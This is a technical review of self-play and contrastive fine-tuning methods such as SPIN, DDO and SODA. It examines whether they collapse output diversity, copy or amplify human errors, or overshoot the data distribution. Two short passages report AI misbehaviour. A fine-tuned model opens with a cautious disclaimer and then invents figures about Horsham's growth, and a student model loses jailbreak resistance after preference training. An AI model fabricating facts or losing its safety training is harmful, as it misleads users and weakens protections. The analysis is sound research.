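Both kinds of starting model occur in practice. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models, three of which had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys. On programming problems, the four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

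### Direct Discriminative Optimization

The most thorough test of a SPIN-like method over many rounds comes from images. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, fine-tune an image generator to tell real images from those of a frozen copy of itself. Their loss is

−E_data[ log σ(λ r(y)) ] − α E_t[ log(1 − σ(λ r(y′))) ]

Here r is the log ratio of the model's probability to the opponent's, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss scores each image separately, so real images don't have to be paired with generated ones. With α = λ = 1, this is the loss that *SPACE* later applied to text with one generated answer per human answer.

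Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited capacity and α = λ = 1, the minimum is at p_data. For other values of λ, they derive the same blend as SPIN's exact update, which overshoots when λ is below 1. This formula holds for only one value of α, which depends on the unknown p_data. In the three-answer example, that value is 1.02 for the flatter model and 1.10 for the sharper one.

They also prove that at α = λ = 1, both KL divergences are at most a constant times the square root of the gap between the loss and its minimum. This requires limits on the log ratios of opponent to data and of model to opponent, and the constants grow exponentially with those limits. If the log ratio of model to opponent can reach 30 nats, the constant for KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) exceeds three million, so the bound is almost useless unless the loss is extremely close to its minimum.

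Zheng and colleagues set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, because the log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands and would otherwise push σ to 0 or 1. At λ = 0.02, an exact round would multiply the model's log-scale error by −49. They acknowledge that the modified loss gives useful gradients early in a round but doesn't converge to the data distribution, so they stop each round early and start another.

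They search α from 0.5 to 6 for their diffusion models. The example of answer lengths shows why this weight matters. In the table below, the opponent is the wide likelihood fit and λ is 0.02. Lower is better in every column.

| Model's answer lengths | KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) | KL(p_θ ‖ p_data) | Contrastive loss, α = 1 | Contrastive loss, α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 words, s.d. 32 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1.386 | 3.47 |
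| 100 words, s.d. 10 | 8.3 | 0.69 | 1.404 | 3.28 |
| 130 words, s.d. 10 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 1.468 | 3.03 |

With equal weights, the wide model remains the best of the three. When the opponent's answers count four times as much, the narrow model beats it, and a model that writes about 130 words does better still, although people almost never write answers that long. Putting more weight on the model's own answers therefore narrows what it writes, but the loss mainly rewards the model for differing from the opponent. Deciding when to stop requires a measure other than the loss.

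Zheng and colleagues use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this. In each round on diffusion models, about 20 machines train with different values of α and λ. The checkpoint with the lowest FID becomes the next opponent. They ran dozens of rounds in total:

| Images | Rounds | FID before | FID after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no class given | 12 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, class given | 16 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
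| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 24 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels | 28 | 1.96 | 1.26 |

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, continued likelihood training did not lower FID, and raised it when the run discarded the optimiser's stored state. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mode-covering divergence and partly to how well trained the model already was.

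That can't be the whole explanation, since a contrastive step from the best likelihood fit should also average to zero. The weight α probably supplies part of the signal, and the sampler is another likely source. A diffusion model generates images with an approximate numerical procedure, and the loss also only approximates their likelihood, so the generated images don't exactly follow the distribution implied by the loss.

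The method also improved VAR, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two rounds lowered the larger version's FID from 4.74 to 1.79 without guidance, a technique that steers images toward their class. VAR's developers normally discard unlikely tokens when sampling, but this was unnecessary after the training. The original model probably spread its probability too widely, and the contrast usefully narrowed it.

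### What FID can show about variety

FID uses an image classifier to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the means and covariances of those numbers for real and generated images. If each image were reduced to a single number, FID would equal the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It therefore rises when generated images vary too little or too much, but doesn't show which.

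Applied to the answer lengths, this distance is zero for the wide model because its mean and variance match those of the human answers, even though a quarter of its answers have lengths that people rarely choose. For the narrow model of long answers, it is about 1,370. So FID readily detects a model that has lost half its range, but it can miss errors that leave the mean and variance unchanged, and it hardly changes when a model loses a few rare kinds of image.

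The large drops in FID are therefore good evidence against severe collapse in these experiments. They are weaker evidence that the models recovered the data distribution, because Zheng and colleagues used FID to choose settings and checkpoints in every round. The paper reports no separate measure of coverage, such as recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover.

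### Separate discriminators for text

Early results from adversarial training of text generators were disappointing. A model can raise the quality of its text by giving up variety, for example by sampling at a lower temperature. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) therefore compares models over a range of temperatures and plots quality against diversity. On every metric in the study, likelihood-trained models had a better trade-off than generative adversarial networks (GANs).

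*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which narrowed the gap with likelihood training. ScratchGAN did slightly better on a text version of FID, but scores from separate language models suggested that the likelihood-trained model's text was more diverse.

Later work with larger models is more favorable to adversarial and related methods. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared likelihood training with two forms of imitation learning. One trains a discriminator on the model's own output. The other, IQLearn, needs only the reference data and adds a term to the likelihood loss that takes later tokens into account. The paper measured task performance and Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a model's outputs share, so a lower score means more variety.

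Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the imitation methods matched or beat likelihood training on summarisation and maths problems while producing more varied output. But IQLearn achieved much of this without using any generated answers, so the gain in variety doesn't depend on contrasting human text with the model's own. They also treat more variety as better, whereas a model that recovers the human distribution has to be as varied as human text.

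Recent work on distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers, has returned to separate discriminators. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The student learns by reinforcement to write answers that score well, while the discriminator keeps updating.

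This design uses the same comparison as SPIN but follows the gradient of a different divergence. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best discriminator score is the log density ratio of teacher to student, plus a constant for each prompt. Averaged over the student's own answers, this score is −KL(p_θ ‖ p_data) plus a constant. With a perfect discriminator, the basic reinforcement step therefore follows the gradient of the mode-seeking divergence, while SPIN's first step follows that of the mode-covering one.

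Ye and colleagues observed the difference in a toy experiment. The teacher was a distribution over ten outcomes with several peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. SFT spread the student's probability over all ten outcomes, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks the student could reach.

In the paper's main experiments, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 with a GPT-4o judge after adversarial training, compared with 50.6 after SFT and 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. While improving the student's score, adversarial training moved its average answer length from 322 tokens to 439, further from the teacher's 329. The paper reports no measure of variety.

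A discriminator can also lose its ability to recognize a kind of bad answer if the student briefly stops producing it, because that answer disappears from the discriminator's training data. The student may later produce it again. Ma and colleagues counter this by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps, which raised judges' scores by one to two percentage points on average. They tested each model by always choosing its most likely next token, which yields only one answer per prompt, so their results don't show how varied a model's answers are.

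### Pushing away from an older model

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the discriminator and uses SPIN's loss. It collects the student's answers before any training, briefly trains the student with SFT on the teacher's answers, and then contrasts the teacher's answers with the student's old ones. It calls the effect "mode pruning", the removal of the student's bad habits.

The loss measures scores relative to q_w, the student after SFT, while the negative answers come from q_0, the student before SFT. The exact minimum is proportional to q_w · (p_data/q_0)^(1/λ). If SFT had already brought the student to p_data, the next step at λ = 1 would move it to a distribution proportional to p_data²/q_0, just as SPIN would at λ = 1/2. With the flatter model in the three-answer example as q_0, the answers would have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, so the contrast would make a correct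 model too sharp.

The results are consistent with some exaggeration. An eight-billion-parameter student scored above its teacher on all four test sets, by up to two points, whereas a student that matched the teacher should score about the same. Replacing the old answers with fresh ones partway through training lowered the scores, even though fresh answers would make the exact minimum more accurate. The higher entropy that the paper reports doesn't show how varied the answers are, because it measures the spread of values inside the network.

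Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use one model both to write text and to judge whether text is real. They argue that the model doesn't collapse. After it was trained on grade-school maths problems, 28% of the problems it wrote began with "A bakery", 10% with "A bakery makes" and 1.25% with "A bakery makes cupcakes". They take the decline as evidence of variety, but a longer opening can't be more common than the shorter one it extends. A fair test would compare these shares with those in the human problems, which the paper doesn't report.

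The judge in the same model gives more reason to doubt that the generated problems match the real ones. After one round, it gave real problems an average probability above 0.9 of being real and generated ones below 0.2. Real problems left out of its training data scored about as high as those included, so it was not just memorising. Wu and colleagues couldn't themselves see the pattern that distinguished the generated problems.

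### Scarce measurements for SPIN

I found no study that measures the variety of a model's answers before and after SPIN and compares it with human variety. The published results for each round are mainly test scores. Two related studies partly address this. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts its method with SPIN and adds a reward for entropy, but it mainly addresses the loss of variety under SFT. *RSPO* (2025) measures Self-BLEU over 16 answers per prompt, but its self-play uses a preference model instead of human answers.

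In a synthetic example, *RSPO* finds that self-play without a penalty can settle on one answer when several are equally good. In its language model experiments, a reverse-KL penalty for moving away from the starting model increased variety the most. This is consistent with the mode-seeking argument, because the penalty pulls toward a starting model whose answers are already varied.

Even the baseline's effect on diversity is uncertain. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) finds that SFT on game moves quickly makes models almost deterministic, long before they become accurate. The claim that likelihood training spreads probability concerns models with limited capacity and plenty of data. With only one recorded answer per situation, repeated training can instead push the probability of every other answer toward zero. Training on several good moves per situation preserved much more variety.

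Random fitting errors also reduce variety on average. If people split evenly between two answers, half the training runs might end at 60–40 and the other half at 40–60. The average across runs would be correct, but every run would have a collision ratio of 1.04. Skobelev and colleagues show that systematic errors can outweigh this effect and make output either more or less varied. With enough human data, SFT moved their models' median collision ratios toward 1 from above and below.

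They also prove that the model's collision probability differs from people's by at most the square root of KL(p_data ‖ p_θ). The bound is useful for short survey answers but uninformative once the divergence exceeds one nat, and a long answer can easily have a divergence of 30 nats.

### How to test it

SPIN runs already compute the log-probabilities needed for a simple check of whether the model has more entropy than the human answers. At the start of a round, the generated answers come from the current model, so the average of −log p_θ over them estimates the model's entropy. The same average over human answers can't be lower than the human entropy. So if the human answers have a higher average log-probability than the model's own, the model has more entropy than people do. The reverse result is inconclusive, because either a narrow model or a poor fit to the human answers could produce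 it. The check requires sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

Wang and colleagues plotted these log-probabilities for SPIN over each round of training. The frozen opponent generates the answers used in a round, so only the starting point of each curve estimates the current model's entropy.

Entropy alone wouldn't settle the question. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) finds that the same increase in entropy per token comes with almost three times as large an increase in variety of meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models. Counts of distinct word sequences can also mislead, because a model can phrase one idea in many ways. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), such a count stayed level or rose while variety of meaning fell.

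A proper test needs prompts that many people have answered, such as survey questions or programming problems with many accepted solutions. It should start with one model that is too varied and one that repeats itself too much, and train each with SFT, SPIN at λ = 0.1 and SPIN at λ = 1. After every round, each model would write about 50 answers per prompt, giving about 1,225 pairs to compare. The main measure would be a collision ratio based on similarity of meaning, with entropy, distinct word sequences and quality over a range of temperatures as secondary measures. The comparison should control for length, because SPIN's first round can make answers much longer.

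If SPIN corrects the model's distribution, the collision ratio should end near 1 for both starting models. If it overshoots, the model that began with too much variety should end above 1 and the other below 1. If SPIN generally narrows what a model says, both would end above 1.

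## Errors in the human data: copied, diluted or amplified?

If training succeeds completely, the model's distribution matches the human one, so the model makes the same mistakes as people, equally often. If people get 10% of answers wrong and the model started at 5%, training doubles its error rate. The loss doesn't prevent this, because the human answer counts as better even when it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the trained model's performance. Zeng and colleagues similarly describe what SPIN recovers as a "demonstration-level policy", a model that answers as its demonstrators do. But if a model is already better than its demonstrators, training pulls it down toward their level.

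### A demonstrator that errs more than the model

If an answer can only be right or wrong, the exact update multiplies the model's odds of being wrong by (human odds/model odds)^(1/λ). Here is one round with people who are wrong 10% of the time:

| λ | Model starts at 5% errors | Model starts at 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 19% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.008% |

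An exact round pushes an error above the human rate if the error is more common in the human data than in the opponent's answers and the update overshoots. If the model starts out making the error more often than people do, an overshoot takes its error rate below the human rate, and the next round pushes it back up.

Real rounds stop well before the exact minimum, so the 99% is not a forecast.

Training can amplify a human error even when the model and the human data have the same overall error rate, if their errors are of different kinds. Suppose people repeat a popular myth in 8% of answers and invent a figure in 2%, while the model repeats the myth in 1% and invents a figure in 9%, so both are wrong 10% of the time. One exact round at λ = 1/2 nearly eliminates the invented figures, but the model then repeats the myth in 41% of its answers.

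The closest experiment to a SPIN round with a worse demonstrator comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it with DPO, whose loss has the same form as SPIN's, to prefer the answers of a weaker three-billion-parameter model over its own. Both models always chose the most likely next token, whereas SPIN samples. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

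| Model | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker 3B model | 57.8 |
| 8B model before training | 63.9 |
| After preferring the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |
| After preferring its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| After SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |

The 8B model got worse, as the theory predicts, but it lost only 0.7 of the 6.1 points that separated it from its demonstrator. SFT on the model's own answers lowered its score slightly more, so side effects of training or chance could explain much of this small drop. In another experiment, SFT on answers from a variety of weaker models lowered the same model's average to 56.1. The two experiments used different data, so the comparison isn't exact, but likelihood training may well copy a weak demonstrator more fully than one short round of contrastive training does.

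### Learning what marks an answer as human

Training favours any feature that is more common in the reference answers than in the opponent's, whether or not it improves them. Geng and colleagues show this with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1 and turned almost every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4.

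So SFT moved the model toward three headings, while the contrast taught it to use more. SPIN would not make this mistake at first, because its rejected answers would come from the model itself. Contrasting preferred answers that have three headings with rejected ones that have about six would teach the model to use fewer. But if training overshot, the model might stop using headings altogether.

The sample answers Chen and colleagues published suggest that a model can learn a surface feature without the substance behind it. The clearest case is a question about how economic growth in the town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. In the reference answer, the respondent says they have no access to the latest data and suggests checking official statistics. The starting model instead answered that Horsham was growing significantly faster, citing "the given material" although the prompt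 contained none.

After each of the three rounds shown, the model opens with a disclaimer much like the reference answer's, but then continues differently:

- **Round 1:** It calls Horsham prosperous and names the drug company Novartis as a local employer.
- **Round 2:** It cites recent reports and lists the main industries, but gives no growth rate.
- **Round 3:** It cites a 2019 report by the consultancy PwC, with forecast growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the south east of England.

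In the reference answer, "however" introduces the advice to look up the figures. The model has learned the cautious opening, but in all three of its later answers "however" introduces claims about the town instead.

It may have learned this pattern from other reference answers, such as the Southampton one, which follows its disclaimer with a claim about buses. ChatGPT may have had good grounds for that claim. But a smaller model that copies the form without the knowledge has to invent a claim, so even entirely correct reference answers can teach a model to make things up.

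The disclaimer also makes the two answers easy to tell apart, so training soon gives the pair less weight and does less to correct any invented figures later in the answer.

The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90 over four rounds, while another pass of SFT raised it only to 44.39. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't conflict with the Horsham answer. This version of TruthfulQA supplies true and false answers and measures how much of the model's probability goes to the true ones, rather than checking what the model writes. A model can get better at this and still invent a statistic when it writes freely. A general preference for cautious wording might also raise the score.

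One selected example can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't prove that the forecast is false, since PwC could have published such a report. A better test would count the disclaimers and check the specific figures in a large random sample of answers after each round. This would show whether training reduces fabrication or only adds disclaimers to it.

### When different people make different mistakes

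Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that matches a group of people can't be more accurate than the best of them if they all contribute equally to every question. The model's expected accuracy is the average of the people's accuracies, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it.

People tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 95% of the time about law and 60% about medicine, and a doctor the reverse. Each is right 77.5% of the time across both subjects. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, a model that copies the combined answers exactly is right 91.5% of the time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. The ceiling on the model's accuracy therefore depends on who answered each question and can be well above any one person's overall accuracy.

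Sampling at a low temperature can raise accuracy further, because it works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games, each limited to players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

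Abreu and colleagues found a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When the model always chose its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities and the right one was usually the most common. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

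This depends on people making different errors. If 60% of people believe the same myth, a model that always gives the most common answer will repeat that myth every time.

Overshoot in SPIN can have the same effect as a low temperature. If the opponent gives every answer the same probability, the exact update is proportional to p_data^(1/λ), which is the human distribution at temperature λ. At λ = 1/2, an error that people make 10% of the time falls to 1.2%, while a myth that 60% believe rises to 69%. A model that starts out weak could therefore briefly outperform its demonstrators.

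A model that starts out better than its demonstrator can still benefit from learning from it if the two make different mistakes. For simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, Geng and colleagues prove that learning to prefer one teacher's labels over a less accurate teacher's usually helps, even if the student is better than both. Their theorem doesn't cover SPIN, where the rejected teacher is the student itself and may be the more accurate of the two, but we can use the same geometry to work out what happens in that case.

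Suppose a student classifier is wrong 5% of the time, its demonstrator is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Training moves the student in a straight line toward the demonstrator. A fifth of the way along, the student's error rate has fallen to about 4.5%, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. It returns to 5% about two-fifths of the way along and reaches 10% at the end. Training toward a worse demonstrator can therefore help the student if it stops early enough, though a language model is much more complicated than this classifier.

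### How a small bias becomes a large one

Choosing the most likely answer removes rare errors but exaggerates a slight bias that most people share. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements chose it 65% of the time.

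Glickman and Sharot then trained the network on other labels with the same three-point bias:

| Training labels | Labels that match the true average | Bias in labels | Bias in network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

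When the labels are random, the faces can't help predict them, so the best guess is always "more sad". A model that sampled from the label distribution would choose "more sad" only 53% of the time. Whether a model samples or always picks the most likely label matters more when the human data is noisier.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found similar amplification. In types of scene where about 70% of the human labels were "female", an image-labelling model predicted "female" 90% of the time. They then repeatedly retrained it on a growing dataset that included its own labels. After 16 rounds, it predicted "female" 95% of the time if half of each new batch came from the model and 97% if four-fifths did.

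They also prove a limit on this growth. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the total amplification is at most (m + k)/m times the bias that one round of training can add. If four-fifths of the added labels come from the model, the limit is five times that bias. The limit assumes that the bias one round can add doesn't grow as the dataset does. It was uninformative for the image labels, because the first model's bias was already so large that the limit soon exceeded 100%.

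How a model generated text made a similar difference. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

SPIN shouldn't build up bias in the same way, because it trains the model against its own outputs. But even a SPIN model that matched people perfectly would exaggerate their shared biases if it always gave its most likely answer. This could contribute to results like those in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, where GPT-4o's judgements of competence from faces appeared more biased than people's. However, the prompts told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, and the study compared the model with human participants, not with its training data.

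### Changing the target

Li and colleagues, who analyze SPIN as imitation learning, note that the model's answer is sometimes as good as the reference answer or better, and they call the resulting training signal ambiguous or misspecified. That description is right if the goal is good answers, but if the goal is to match the human distribution, the signal is correct and the problem is the goal. Their method, SPIF, limits how far each step moves the model but still moves it toward human errors. Chen and colleagues suggest a target that changes during training but don't specify one.

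The simplest change is to filter the reference answers. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The new target has an error rate of 2.3%, so a model that starts at 5% now improves by matching it. If the filter still removes 5% of the right answers, it has to catch at least 55% of the wrong ones to avoid making this model worse. The filter will probably catch careless slips more easily than misconceptions that its designers share. It may also remove unusual but correct answers, which reduces variety.

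A verifier, such as a program that checks a maths answer, can filter pairs instead. If it discards every pair in which the human is wrong and the model is right, no remaining pair favours a wrong answer over a right one, so exact training drives the error rate to zero. The target becomes correct answers rather than human ones, and the method works only where a program can check correctness. Checking only the final number would also let faulty reasoning through, and no simple program could have checked the Horsham answer.

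Training on preference labels aims the model at a judge's preferences instead of the human distribution. Li and colleagues fit several such methods, including iterative DPO, into the same framework as SPIN. In these methods a judge ranks the model's own answers, so the model can improve beyond any human demonstrator, but nothing keeps its writing close to human text. When Chen and colleagues followed SPIN with DPO on answers ranked by GPT-4, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 54.90 to 60.07, while its score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell from 38.97 to 37.98.

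Language model judges have biases too. Geng and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the same pairs of answers: having GPT-4o judge them, and always preferring the larger model's answer. The labels agreed 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, probably because such judges tend to favour length.

Simply preferring the larger model's answer changes the target by replacing the rejected answers. Suppose the student is wrong 5% of the time, the preferred source 10% and the rejected source 20%. An exact round at λ = 1 lowers the student's error rate to 2.3%, although both sources make more errors than the student. SPIN can't do this because its rejected answers always come from the model it is training.

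Geng and colleagues tried this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, over those from a smaller Qwen model, which averaged 45.8. The Tülu model's average rose to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached when trained on preference data from much stronger models.

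But the student can also learn the ways the preferred source is worse. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety training) than the smaller one. After training, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this difference along with the useful ones. The other preference datasets they tested also lowered resistance, though by less, so the prompts may be partly responsible.
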